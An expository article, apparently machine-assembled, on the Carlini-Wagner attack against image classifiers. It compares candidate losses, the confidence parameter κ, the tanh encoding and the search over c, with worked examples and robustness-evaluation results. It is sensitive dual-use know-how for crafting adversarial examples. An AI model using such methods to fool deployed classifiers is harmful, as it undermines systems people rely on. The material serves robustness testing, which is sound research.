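# The Carlini-Wagner adversarial attack and its use in training attack generators such as AdvGAN

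## Classifiers, adversarial examples and how attacks are measured

The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack is a method for finding a small change to an input that makes a neural network classifier give a particular wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016) proposed it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* as a test that every new defence should face. The attack runs a new numerical optimisation for each input. AdvGAN (2018) uses the same loss to train a second network that outputs such a change for any input in a single pass. Researchers use both mainly to measure how robust image classifiers are.

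### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image of h by w pixels is a vector x with h·w entries, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour image has three entries per pixel. Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. MNIST has ten classes of handwritten digits, at 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 entries each. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small colour photographs, with 3,072 entries each. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. Inception v3, the ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes 299 by 299 colour pixels, or 268,203 entries.

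The network turns x into one score per class. These scores, the logits Z(x), can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, F(x), by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and ship, and a picture of a cat gets the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's label, C(x), is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

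Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training such a network. For a given class it equals minus the natural logarithm of that class's probability, so in this example it is 0.41 for cat and 2.41 for ship. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy of the correct class. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes x instead. If a slight change to the picture moves the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the probabilities become 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10, the cross-entropy of cat rises to 0.90, and the label changes to dog. The attacker can find which way to change each pixel by using backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for the weights during training, because it computes gradients for the input just as easily.

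### Adversarial examples and distance

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change is the perturbation, δ. A targeted attack tries to produce one chosen wrong label, the target class t, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner state the targeted problem like this:

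minimise D(x, x + δ) over δ, such that C(x + δ) = t and every entry of x + δ lies in [0, 1].

D is a measure of distance, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends a good deal on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for three cases. The average case uses a random wrong class as the target, the best case uses the wrong class that turned out to be easiest to reach, and the worst case uses the one that turned out to be hardest.

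Three distances are in common use.

- L0 is the number of pixels that changed.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

The L0, L2 and L∞ distances can disagree badly about which of two changes is larger. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L∞ distance of 0.1. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 under all three. The first change is therefore a tenth the size of the second under L∞ but 784 times its size under L0. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three perfectly matches what people see, and a result under one distance does not carry over to another. Units also need checking because some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255, where an L∞ limit of 8 is equivalent to about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

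### What the attacker has access to

A white-box attacker has the model's weights throughout. A black-box attacker never has them and can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be full probabilities or just a label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma et al., 2019) places the semi-whitebox attacker between the two. This attacker needs the model only while training a generator, a network that produces adversarial examples. For testing a defence, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends assuming a white-box attacker who also knows how the defence works. Robustness to that attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

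Black-box attacks are possible largely because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks of different widths. Examples made on the wider network caused 20.3% error on the narrower one, while random noise of a larger average size caused none. Examples made on the narrower network caused only 6.6% error on the wider one, so transfer occurs but is inconsistent. A black-box attacker can exploit transfer by training a local substitute model to copy the black-box model's outputs, then running a white-box attack on the substitute.

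The generator in the semi-whitebox case comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which trained two networks against each other to produce realistic images. The generator, G, turns random noise z into an image. The discriminator, D (here a network, not a distance), receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. D trains to maximise the average of log D(x) over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones. G trains to minimise the second term by producing images that D rates as likely to be real. The two take turns, with one or more update steps for D and then one for G. The paper compares them to police and counterfeiters, who each improve in response to the other. Early in training, D rejects G's poor images with near certainty and the second term becomes almost flat, so in practice G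 maximises log D(G(z)) instead, which gives it a stronger gradient. AdvGAN uses this setup and adds the C&W loss.

### Two kinds of attack report two kinds of number

A minimum-norm attack, such as the C&W attack, tries to solve the problem stated above by finding the smallest perturbation that works. A fixed-budget attack instead sets a limit ε on the size of δ and searches within that limit for the most damaging perturbation, usually the one with the highest loss on the correct class.

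The first kind yields a distance for each image, and papers report the mean or the median. The second yields an attack success rate, the share of inputs for which the attack gets the wrong answer it sought, at one chosen ε. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, point out that these figures do not allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of attack. An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Take two classifiers and five images, and suppose that an ideal attack finds these smallest distances:

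| | Smallest distances | Median | Mean | Success rate at ε = 0.5 | Success rate at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 40% | 60% |
| Classifier B | 0.55, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0% | 100% |

B looks more robust by the median and at ε = 0.5, but A looks more robust by the mean and at ε = 1. Plotting the success rate against every ε avoids this problem. A minimum-norm attack gives the curve directly, because an image counts as a success at any ε at or above its distance. A fixed-budget attack needs a search over ε for each image to produce the same curve, and Cinà and colleagues ran their fixed-budget attacks that way.

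Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation up to size ε. For untargeted attacks, Cinà and colleagues compute it as one minus the success rate, counting an image that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation as a success at distance zero. Other papers attack only the images that the classifier first gets right, so a classifier with 80% ordinary accuracy and a 90% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 8%, not the 10% given by one minus the success rate. Robust accuracy cannot be calculated from a targeted success rate, because an attack that misses its target label may still cause a different wrong label.

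### The earlier attacks

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation δ that satisfied C(x + δ) = t. This condition is hard to handle directly, so they replaced it with a penalty, the cross-entropy of the target class. They minimised a weighted sum of this penalty and the length of δ, and searched over the weight for the closest image that still got the label t. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients, in a version that keeps each image value between 0 and 1. It found an adversarial example for every sample they tried. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich", with an average change per value of about 0.0065. The C&W attack keeps this plan but replaces the cross-entropy with a margin between logits.

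L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got by with a single gradient. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) sets

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)),

where J is the cross-entropy, y the correct class and ∇ the gradient with respect to the input. Every value moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. (A targeted version subtracts the sign of the gradient of J(x, t).) The reasoning behind it is that networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, such a step shifts the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels while the L∞ distance stays at ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks got 89.4% of the resulting images wrong.

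Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step with a smaller size α:

x₀ = x, and xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y))),

where Clip pulls every value back to within ε of the original and into the valid range. Recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attack follow the curves of the loss, and at small ε it beat the single step on ImageNet. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is nearly the same procedure from a random starting point within the budget. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated, much worse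 perturbations might exist. FGSM and PGD remain common baselines, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison of attacks on image and text classifiers, still uses both.

Adversarial training is a defence that runs an attack during training and teaches the network to label the resulting images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that the networks they trained on FGSM examples at large ε showed no robustness to PGD, so they trained on PGD examples instead.

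### Why a defender runs attacks

A defender may be concerned about a real adversary, or may only want to know how a system behaves in the worst case. Random testing is poor at finding the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attack searches for it directly.

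What the defender learns depends on whether the attack succeeds. An adversarial example at distance 0.6 settles that the smallest one is at 0.6 or nearer, so a successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness. A failed attack proves nothing, because a better one may succeed. Mądry and colleagues' own results show the bound coming down as the attack improves. Within each column the network and the budget are the same, and only the attack differs:

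| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST, L∞ limit 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, L∞ limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. Even a long PGD run can overestimate robust accuracy by a large margin. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that a different type of attack gave an upper bound on one adversarially trained MNIST classifier's robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points below the bound from PGD.

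Running several attacks helps measure robustness if the defender combines their results image by image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, warns against the common practice of reporting only the most successful attack. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, each has a 50% success rate, but no image withstands both, so the robust accuracy is zero. A guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within ε changes the label. Such proofs exist for some networks, but they often require too much computation even for networks of modest size, and they cover only the specific images that were checked.

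## Choosing the loss: why Carlini and Wagner used a margin between logits

The targeted problem contains the condition C(x + δ) = t, and gradient descent cannot work with it. A classifier's label stays the same across whole regions of inputs and jumps at the boundaries between them. Its gradient is zero inside every region, so it carries no information about which way the target class lies or how far off it is. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for a stand-in, a function f with a useful gradient and the property that

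C(x + δ) = t exactly when f(x + δ) ≤ 0.

With such an f, the attack becomes

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ) over δ, such that every entry of x + δ lies in [0, 1].

The constant c weighs f against the size of the perturbation, and the attack searches for a good value of c for each image. The L-BFGS attack used cross-entropy as f, and Carlini and Wagner tested whether another choice would work better.

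### The seven candidates

In the table below, Fₜ is the target's probability, Fₒ is the highest probability among the other classes, and Zₜ and Zₒ are the corresponding logits. [u]⁺ is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, and softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of it. The last two columns give the results on MNIST with random target classes.

| Loss | Formula | f ≤ 0 when | Mean L2 distance | Success rate |
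|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy of t, minus 1 | Fₜ ≥ 0.37 | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | [Fₒ − Fₜ]⁺ | Fₜ ≥ Fₒ | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | softplus(Fₒ − Fₜ) − log 2 | Fₜ ≥ Fₒ | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | [0.5 − Fₜ]⁺ | Fₜ ≥ 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | −log(2Fₜ − 2), as printed | (undefined) | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | [Zₒ − Zₜ]⁺ | Zₜ ≥ Zₒ | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(Zₒ − Zₜ) − log 2 | Zₜ ≥ Zₒ | 3.53 | 100% |

The cross-entropy losses are f1 and probably f5, and both formulas have errors in the paper. The printed f1 has a minus sign before the cross-entropy, so minimising it would push the image away from the target class. The table shows it with the sign corrected. Even the corrected f1 lacks the required property, because it is below zero when the target has probability 0.4, although another class may have 0.6. The printed f5 takes the logarithm of a negative number for any probability below one. The obvious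 repair, −log(2Fₜ), equals the cross-entropy minus log 2, so it would have the same gradient as the corrected f1. But the two losses gave different distances, so we can't tell from the formulas what Carlini and Wagner ran, and the gap between f1 and f5 is hard to interpret.

The losses f2, f3 and f4 use probabilities. f2 and f3 reach zero when the target's probability equals the highest probability among the other classes. f4 reaches zero only when the target's probability reaches 0.5, which is stricter than necessary, since with ten classes the target can be the most probable class at little more than 0.1. The losses f6 and f7 are the same as f2 and f3 but use logits instead of probabilities. At an exact tie, f2, f3, f6 and f7 are all zero even though the software may report a class other than the target, so an implementation should check the label as well as the loss.

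Carlini and Wagner tested each candidate loss on 1,000 instances, trying 20 values of c per instance and running 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, for each value. They also tried three ways of keeping pixels between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for one of these, the tanh encoding, which the final L2 attack uses. Carlini and Wagner report that the losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

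The means cover only successful attacks, which makes f2 look far better than it was. It has the lowest mean in the table because it failed on 56% of the instances, and those it succeeded on were presumably the easiest. The bias is clearest when the targets get harder. From the easiest target for each image to the hardest, f2's success rate fell from 80% to 18%, and its mean distance fell from 4.55 to 2.93. The mean for f6, which succeeded every time, rose from 1.94 to 6.03, as one would expect.

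Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy (f1) the worst performer of the seven losses. It had the worst mean distances in the table, but it always found an adversarial example, while the three probability losses often did not. The probability losses also depended heavily on how the attack kept pixels valid. With random targets, f2 averaged a distance of 15.06 with 74% success when the attack clipped the pixels after every step, while f6 stayed between 3.41 and 4.11 under all three methods. These distances are useful mainly for ranking the losses, because the finished L2 attack, which is built on f6, averaged only 1.76 on MNIST with random targets.

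### Why one constant does not suit a difference of probabilities

Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits (12, 2, 0), where class 1 is correct and class 2 is the target. The logit margin, Zₒ − Zₜ, is 10. Raising the target's logit by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.1, so the slope has size 1. The probabilities are about 0.99995, 0.00005 and 0.00001, and the difference between the first two, Fₒ − Fₜ, is about 0.9999. Raising the target's logit by 0.1 lowers this difference by about 0.00001, so the slope has size close to 0.0001. By the chain rule, this smaller slope also shrinks the gradient for every pixel.

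The next table shows the size of each loss's slope with respect to the target's logit as an attack moves the two leading logits towards each other at the same rate.

| Logits | Logit margin | Probability difference | Targeted cross-entropy | Untargeted cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 2, 0), original image | 1 | 0.00009 | 1.00 | 0.00005 |
| (9.5, 4.5, 0), halfway | 1 | 0.013 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
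| (7, 7, 0), boundary | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The slope of the probability difference grows more than 5,000-fold on the way to the boundary, which makes c hard to choose. Moving the image a short distance s raises the distance term by s and lowers c · f by at most c · s times the size of f's gradient. Gradient descent therefore leaves the original image only if c exceeds 1 divided by the size of the gradient. (The finished L2 attack squares the distance, so descent can always take a first step, but the squared distance soon outweighs such a small gradient.) A value of c large enough to start the search is far too large near the boundary. There the distance term has little effect, and descent moves in the direction in which f falls fastest, even if a much closer adversarial example lies in another direction.

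Carlini and Wagner tested this explanation on real networks. They moved in a straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to an adversarial example, and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability must then follow an S-shaped curve, flat near the original image and steep near the boundary. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. With those gradients, an attack needs a c of about a million at the start but only about 2 at the end. They also ran the attack with constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, and the average constant for f4 was 10⁶. A logit margin has a roughly constant slope, so one moderate c can balance the two terms throughout the attack.

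### Cross-entropy with and without a target

Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to f1, but it does not fit a cross-entropy that the software computes properly. The targeted cross-entropy is

−log Fₜ = −Zₜ + log(sum of e to the power of each logit).

For the logits (12, 2, 0), the cross-entropy loss is about 10, and its slope with respect to the target's logit is almost exactly one, as the table shows. Taking the logarithm undoes the flattening that the softmax causes. The success rates are consistent with this, since f1 succeeded on every instance, which would be unlikely if its gradients vanished.

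By contrast, untargeted cross-entropy, the loss on the correct class that FGSM and PGD usually raise, has a tiny slope while the classifier is confident. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes untargeted from targeted attacks by writing the gradient as a weighted sum of the gaps between neighbouring logits. Before an untargeted attack succeeds, the gap between the top two logits has weight 1 − p, where p is the highest probability. Before a targeted attack succeeds, that gap has weight p minus the target's probability. When p is 0.99995, the first weight is 0.00005 and the second is 0.9999.

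The formula for the targeted case helps only if the software computes the loss directly from the logits. If a program computes the softmax first and then takes the logarithm, the target's probability can become zero, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds e⁻¹⁰⁴ to zero. Programs usually avoid this by subtracting the largest logit from all the logits and evaluating the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials directly.

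The untargeted problem is serious in practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on a CIFAR-10 network whose logits were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. The attack had almost no effect until they divided the logits by a constant, which changes no label. Yu and colleagues later tested what appears to be the same network, which labels 81.3% of unperturbed images correctly. They measured a robust accuracy of 79.1% using PGD with cross-entropy and 40.1% using PGD with the logit margin. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, also attribute the C&W attack's success against defensive distillation, a defence that makes a network's softmax output extremely confident, to its use of logits.

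On most networks, the choice of loss matters much less. Yu and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 networks under an L∞ limit of 8/255. Excluding the extreme case, the logit margin lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points on 11 networks and raised it by up to 1.0 point on the other three. Cross-entropy was the slightly stronger loss on all five MNIST networks.

Untargeted cross-entropy has another weakness besides rounding, which is that it can be highest at an input the classifier still labels correctly. If the correct class has logit 1 and the two other classes have logits of 0.9 each, the cross-entropy is 1.03 and the label is correct. If the other logits are instead 1.1 and −2, the cross-entropy is only 0.77, but the label is wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a full example with a linear classifier of two inputs and three classes.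 Within a budget of 0.8, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy leaves the label unchanged, while the perturbation with the highest margin changes it.

Cross-entropy also keeps influencing the search after the attack has succeeded. Xu and colleagues point out in their review that the margin loss is zero once the classifier outputs the target label, after which the search only shrinks the distance. In the example above, targeted cross-entropy still has a slope of 0.5 at the boundary, so part of each step goes into making the classifier more confident in the target. This may explain some of the extra distance in f1's results.

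### The final loss and the confidence κ

Carlini and Wagner chose f6 and added one parameter. The C&W loss is

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

The inner expression is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it is positive while another class leads and negative once the target leads. The outer maximum keeps the loss from falling below −κ, where it becomes flat. With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used in their main experiments, the loss is exactly f6 and stops pushing the input at the decision boundary. With κ = 5, it keeps pushing until the target's logit leads by 5, which makes the target at least e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as any other class. The target has caught up whenever f ≤ 0, but it has the full lead of κ only when f = −κ.

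A larger κ requires a larger perturbation but makes adversarial examples more likely to transfer to other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, made adversarial examples on one and tried them on the other while varying κ from 0 to 40. The transfer rate rose linearly until κ reached 20 and then levelled off near 100%. An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation on a network with known weights should leave κ at zero and raise it only when the examples must work on other networks. Since κ is in the units of the logits, the same value may be a relatively smaller margin on a network with larger logits.

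Cross-entropy has no such setting. Its slope shrinks as the target's probability approaches one, falling to about 0.007 when the target's logit leads by 5 and about two billionths when it leads by 20. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that attacks using cross-entropy could not push the logits past a certain limit, but attacks using a logit loss could. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes the same saturation in targeted attacks and suggests continuing to widen the margin so that the examples transfer better.

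The untargeted version puts the correct class y in place of the target and reverses the difference:

f(x′) = max(Z(x′)ᵧ − max over i ≠ y of Z(x′)ᵢ, −κ).

Minimising the untargeted loss lowers the correct class's logit relative to the highest logit among the wrong classes. The wrong class with the highest logit can change during the search. Carlini and Wagner did not test this version when they compared losses. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original input.

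Papers on fixed-budget attacks usually flip the sign, drop κ and maximise the largest incorrect-class logit minus the correct-class logit. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still defines an attack as successful when this margin is at least zero, so a tie between the two logits counts as a success.

### Rescaled logits and the difference-of-logits ratio

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't change its predicted labels, but it makes the margin and its gradient 100 times larger. Croce and Hein object that the C&W loss therefore depends on something irrelevant to the classifier's decisions, and that a defender could in principle use an extreme rescaling to hide the gradient. Rescaling has little effect on the per-image search if the search tries a wide enough range of c and the user rescales κ, because c = 0.01 on the enlarged logits then gives the same objective as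 c = 1 on the original ones. PGD under an L∞ limit uses only the sign of the gradient, so the factor has no effect unless the numbers become too large or too small for the computer to represent. The objection is stronger when the weight on the loss is fixed in advance, as in AdvGAN's training.

Croce and Hein's answer is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which the attacker maximises:

DLR(x, y) = −(zᵧ − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

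Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits (12, 2, 0) with class 1 correct, the loss is −10/12, or −0.83, and it is the same for (1200, 200, 0). The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the predicted label is correct. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) confirms that the sign of the DLR loss, like that of the margin, separates correct labels from errors. Dividing by the gap between the top two logits would not work, because the loss would equal −1 for every correctly labelled input and have no gradient.

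A targeted version replaces the strongest competing class with the target t and divides by z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. This loss is positive when the target's logit exceeds that of the correct class. A positive value guarantees a wrong label but not the label t, because a third class may have a higher logit than both.

The denominator also has drawbacks. It needs a third class, but *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks classifiers with only two, which tell a mark on a ballot from a blank. That paper used the numerator alone, which is the untargeted C&W loss without κ, and the attack worked as intended. The ratio can also improve without bringing the input closer to a wrong label. Lowering the third logit in (12, 2, 0) to −8 raises the DLR loss from −0.83 to −0.5, although the gap between the top two logits is still 10. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin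 Attack* (2022) argues for the plain margin because a classifier withstands every attack exactly when its smallest margin within the perturbation budget stays positive. It also criticises the targeted DLR loss for rescaling the logits badly.

Experiments do not consistently favour either the C&W loss or DLR. Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. With the best of their ordinary PGD settings, the average robust accuracy was 54.8% under cross-entropy, 50.4% under the C&W loss and 50.5% under DLR. With their own version of PGD, which adjusts its step size during the attack, the figures were 54.0%, 49.5% and 48.5%. They preferred DLR because its failures were milder. On single networks, the C&W loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. But in experiments by Yu and colleagues, the C&W loss gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on all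 30 networks. On the network with the vanishing gradients, the figures were 40.1% and 45.1%. Because the results conflict, a tester who has enough compute should run both.

Other losses have since beaten the plain margin in fixed-budget attacks. Yu and colleagues returned to cross-entropy but rescaled the logits at every step to limit rounding errors. This gave a lower robust accuracy than the C&W loss on 29 of the 30 networks, by at most 2.2 points. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) returned to a difference of probabilities, which is f2 in untargeted form without the cut-off at zero. On 29 highly ranked robust networks, this loss gave a measured robust accuracy 0.03 to 1.56 points lower than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin, with the largest reductions on ImageNet.

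That is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's finding. Xie and colleagues' attacks keep the perturbation within a fixed limit, so they have no constant c to balance. They also step by the sign of the gradient, so its size hardly matters. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident too, which leaves their probabilities further from the flat part of the curve. The evidence for the logit margin is strongest in the setting Carlini and Wagner chose it for, where the search must balance the loss against distance at every step.

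## Running the search on one image

The main version of the C&W attack measures distance with L2. For an image x and a target class t, it looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′),

where the first term is the squared L2 distance and f is the C&W loss. Carlini and Wagner search for it as follows.

1. Write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w.
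2. Fix a value of c and minimise the objective with Adam. Keep the closest image so far that gets the target label.
3. Repeat step 2 with other values of c to find the smallest one that succeeds.
4. Repeat the descent from random starting points near the original image.
5. Round every pixel value to one of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store, and check the label again. If rounding has undone the attack, repair the image by changing one pixel at a time.

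The loss needs logits, so the user must supply the network without its softmax, as stated in the instructions for the original code, *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016).

### Keeping pixel values valid

An optimiser that takes unrestricted steps can push a pixel value outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues used a version of L-BFGS that can keep values within set limits, but Adam has no built-in way to do this. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of adding the limits.

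Projection takes a normal step and then clips every pixel value back to the range from 0 to 1. It is simple, but it works poorly with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Clipping changes the image without adjusting the momentum, so the next step is based partly on movement that the clipping undid.

Clipping inside the loss lets the stored pixels take any value and limits only the values passed to the classifier. This doesn't disturb the momentum, but it creates regions where the loss is flat. If a stored value has reached 1.3, the classifier receives 1, and a small change to the stored value doesn't change the loss. The gradient for that pixel is then zero, even if a darker pixel would help the attack.

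The tanh encoding avoids both problems because every real number w gives a valid pixel, but it makes the gradient smaller near black and white. The slope of the pixel value x with respect to w is 2x(1 − x), which is 0.5 at mid-grey, about 0.02 at x = 0.01, and zero at exactly 0 or 1, where w would be infinite. Code therefore shrinks the range of pixel values very slightly before converting the original image to w. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, so they start where the slope is tiny. Adam partly compensates because it scales each variable's step by the size of its recent gradients.

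With the logit margin as the loss, all three methods succeeded on every MNIST instance, and the mean L2 distances were:

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh encoding | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the loss | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |

Clipping inside the loss was clearly worse than projection or the tanh encoding. Projection tied with tanh on the easiest targets and did slightly better on the others. Carlini and Wagner used tanh in the final attack, although these results give no reason to prefer it over projection for this loss.

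### Descending with Adam

Carlini and Wagner also compared Adam with plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam found them much faster. In 92% of runs, Adam was within 5% of the optimum after 1,000 steps, though they ran 10,000 steps to be safe.

Once the target's logit leads by κ, only the distance term acts, and it pulls the image back until the loss takes effect again and pushes it outwards. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes this as oscillation around the margin. The image at the last step may therefore not be the closest one the search found, and it may not even have the target label. To handle this, the L2 code (Carlini, 2016, *l2_attack.py*) checks the label at every step and stores the closest successful image.

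### A worked example with two pixels

The example classifier takes two-pixel images and has two classes, with logits Z₁ = 4x₁ and Z₂ = 4x₂. The image (0.6, 0.4) gets the logits 2.4 and 1.6, so the classifier labels it class 1. The attack's target is class 2, and κ is zero.

The attacker has to close a gap of 0.8 between the logits, either by darkening the first pixel or by brightening the second. Both pixels affect the gap equally, so the shortest route changes them by the same amount, δ = (−d, +d). The squared distance is then 2d², and the margin is (2.4 − 4d) − (1.6 + 4d) = 0.8 − 8d. The objective becomes

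2d² + c · max(0.8 − 8d, 0).

While the margin is positive, the slope of the objective is 4d − 8c, which is zero at d = 2c. The margin reaches zero at d = 0.1. If c is below 0.05, the minimum is at d = 2c, which is less than 0.1, so the attack fails. If c is 0.05 or more, the objective keeps falling until d = 0.1. Beyond that, the loss is flat and a larger d only adds distance, so the minimum is at d = 0.1. The image is then (0.5, 0.5), at an L2 distance of √0.02, or about 0.141.

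A binary search for the smallest c that works might start at 0.5, with 0 as the lower limit. Each c tried becomes the new upper limit if the attack succeeds or the new lower limit if it fails, and the search then tries the midpoint between the limits. In the table, a margin of zero counts as a success.

| Try | c | d at the minimum | Margin | Result | Range left for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | success | 0 to 0.5 |
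| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | success | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0 | success | 0 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0 | success | 0 to 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.0625 | 0.3 | failure | 0.0313 to 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.0469 | 0.0938 | 0.05 | failure | 0.0469 to 0.0625 |
| 7 | 0.0547 | 0.1 | 0 | success | 0.0469 to 0.0547 |
| 8 | 0.0508 | 0.1 | 0 | success | 0.0469 to 0.0508 |
| 9 | 0.0488 | 0.0977 | 0.019 | failure | 0.0488 to 0.0508 |

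Carlini's L2 code tries nine values of c by default. It starts at 0.001 and multiplies by ten until an attack succeeds, which happens at 0.1 in this example. It then bisects between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked.

At d = 0.1 both logits are exactly 2, so the loss is zero, but software that returns the first of two equal entries would still label the image class 1. Real code has to check the predicted label because of ties like this. The oscillation helps because some steps land slightly past the boundary. Another solution is to require a small lead, as the L0 code in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) does by adding 0.01 to the margin, which would move d to 0.10125.

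With κ = 0.4, the loss becomes flat only when 0.8 − 8d = −0.4, so d rises to 0.15. The image is (0.45, 0.55), its logits are 1.8 and 2.2, and its L2 distance is 0.212, 50% more than before. The smallest c that reaches the required lead rises from 0.05 to 0.075. For c between those values, the minimum is still at d = 2c, where the image has the target label but the target's logit leads by less than 0.4. Carlini's L2 code counts such an image as a failure, because it subtracts κ from the target's logit before comparing the classes.

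### Finding c on a real network

Any c above 0.05 gives the same result in the two-pixel example, because the classifier is linear and the direction that lowers the loss fastest is also the shortest way to the boundary. With a real network, the result depends on c. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. It rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but those larger values produced adversarial examples further from the original image.

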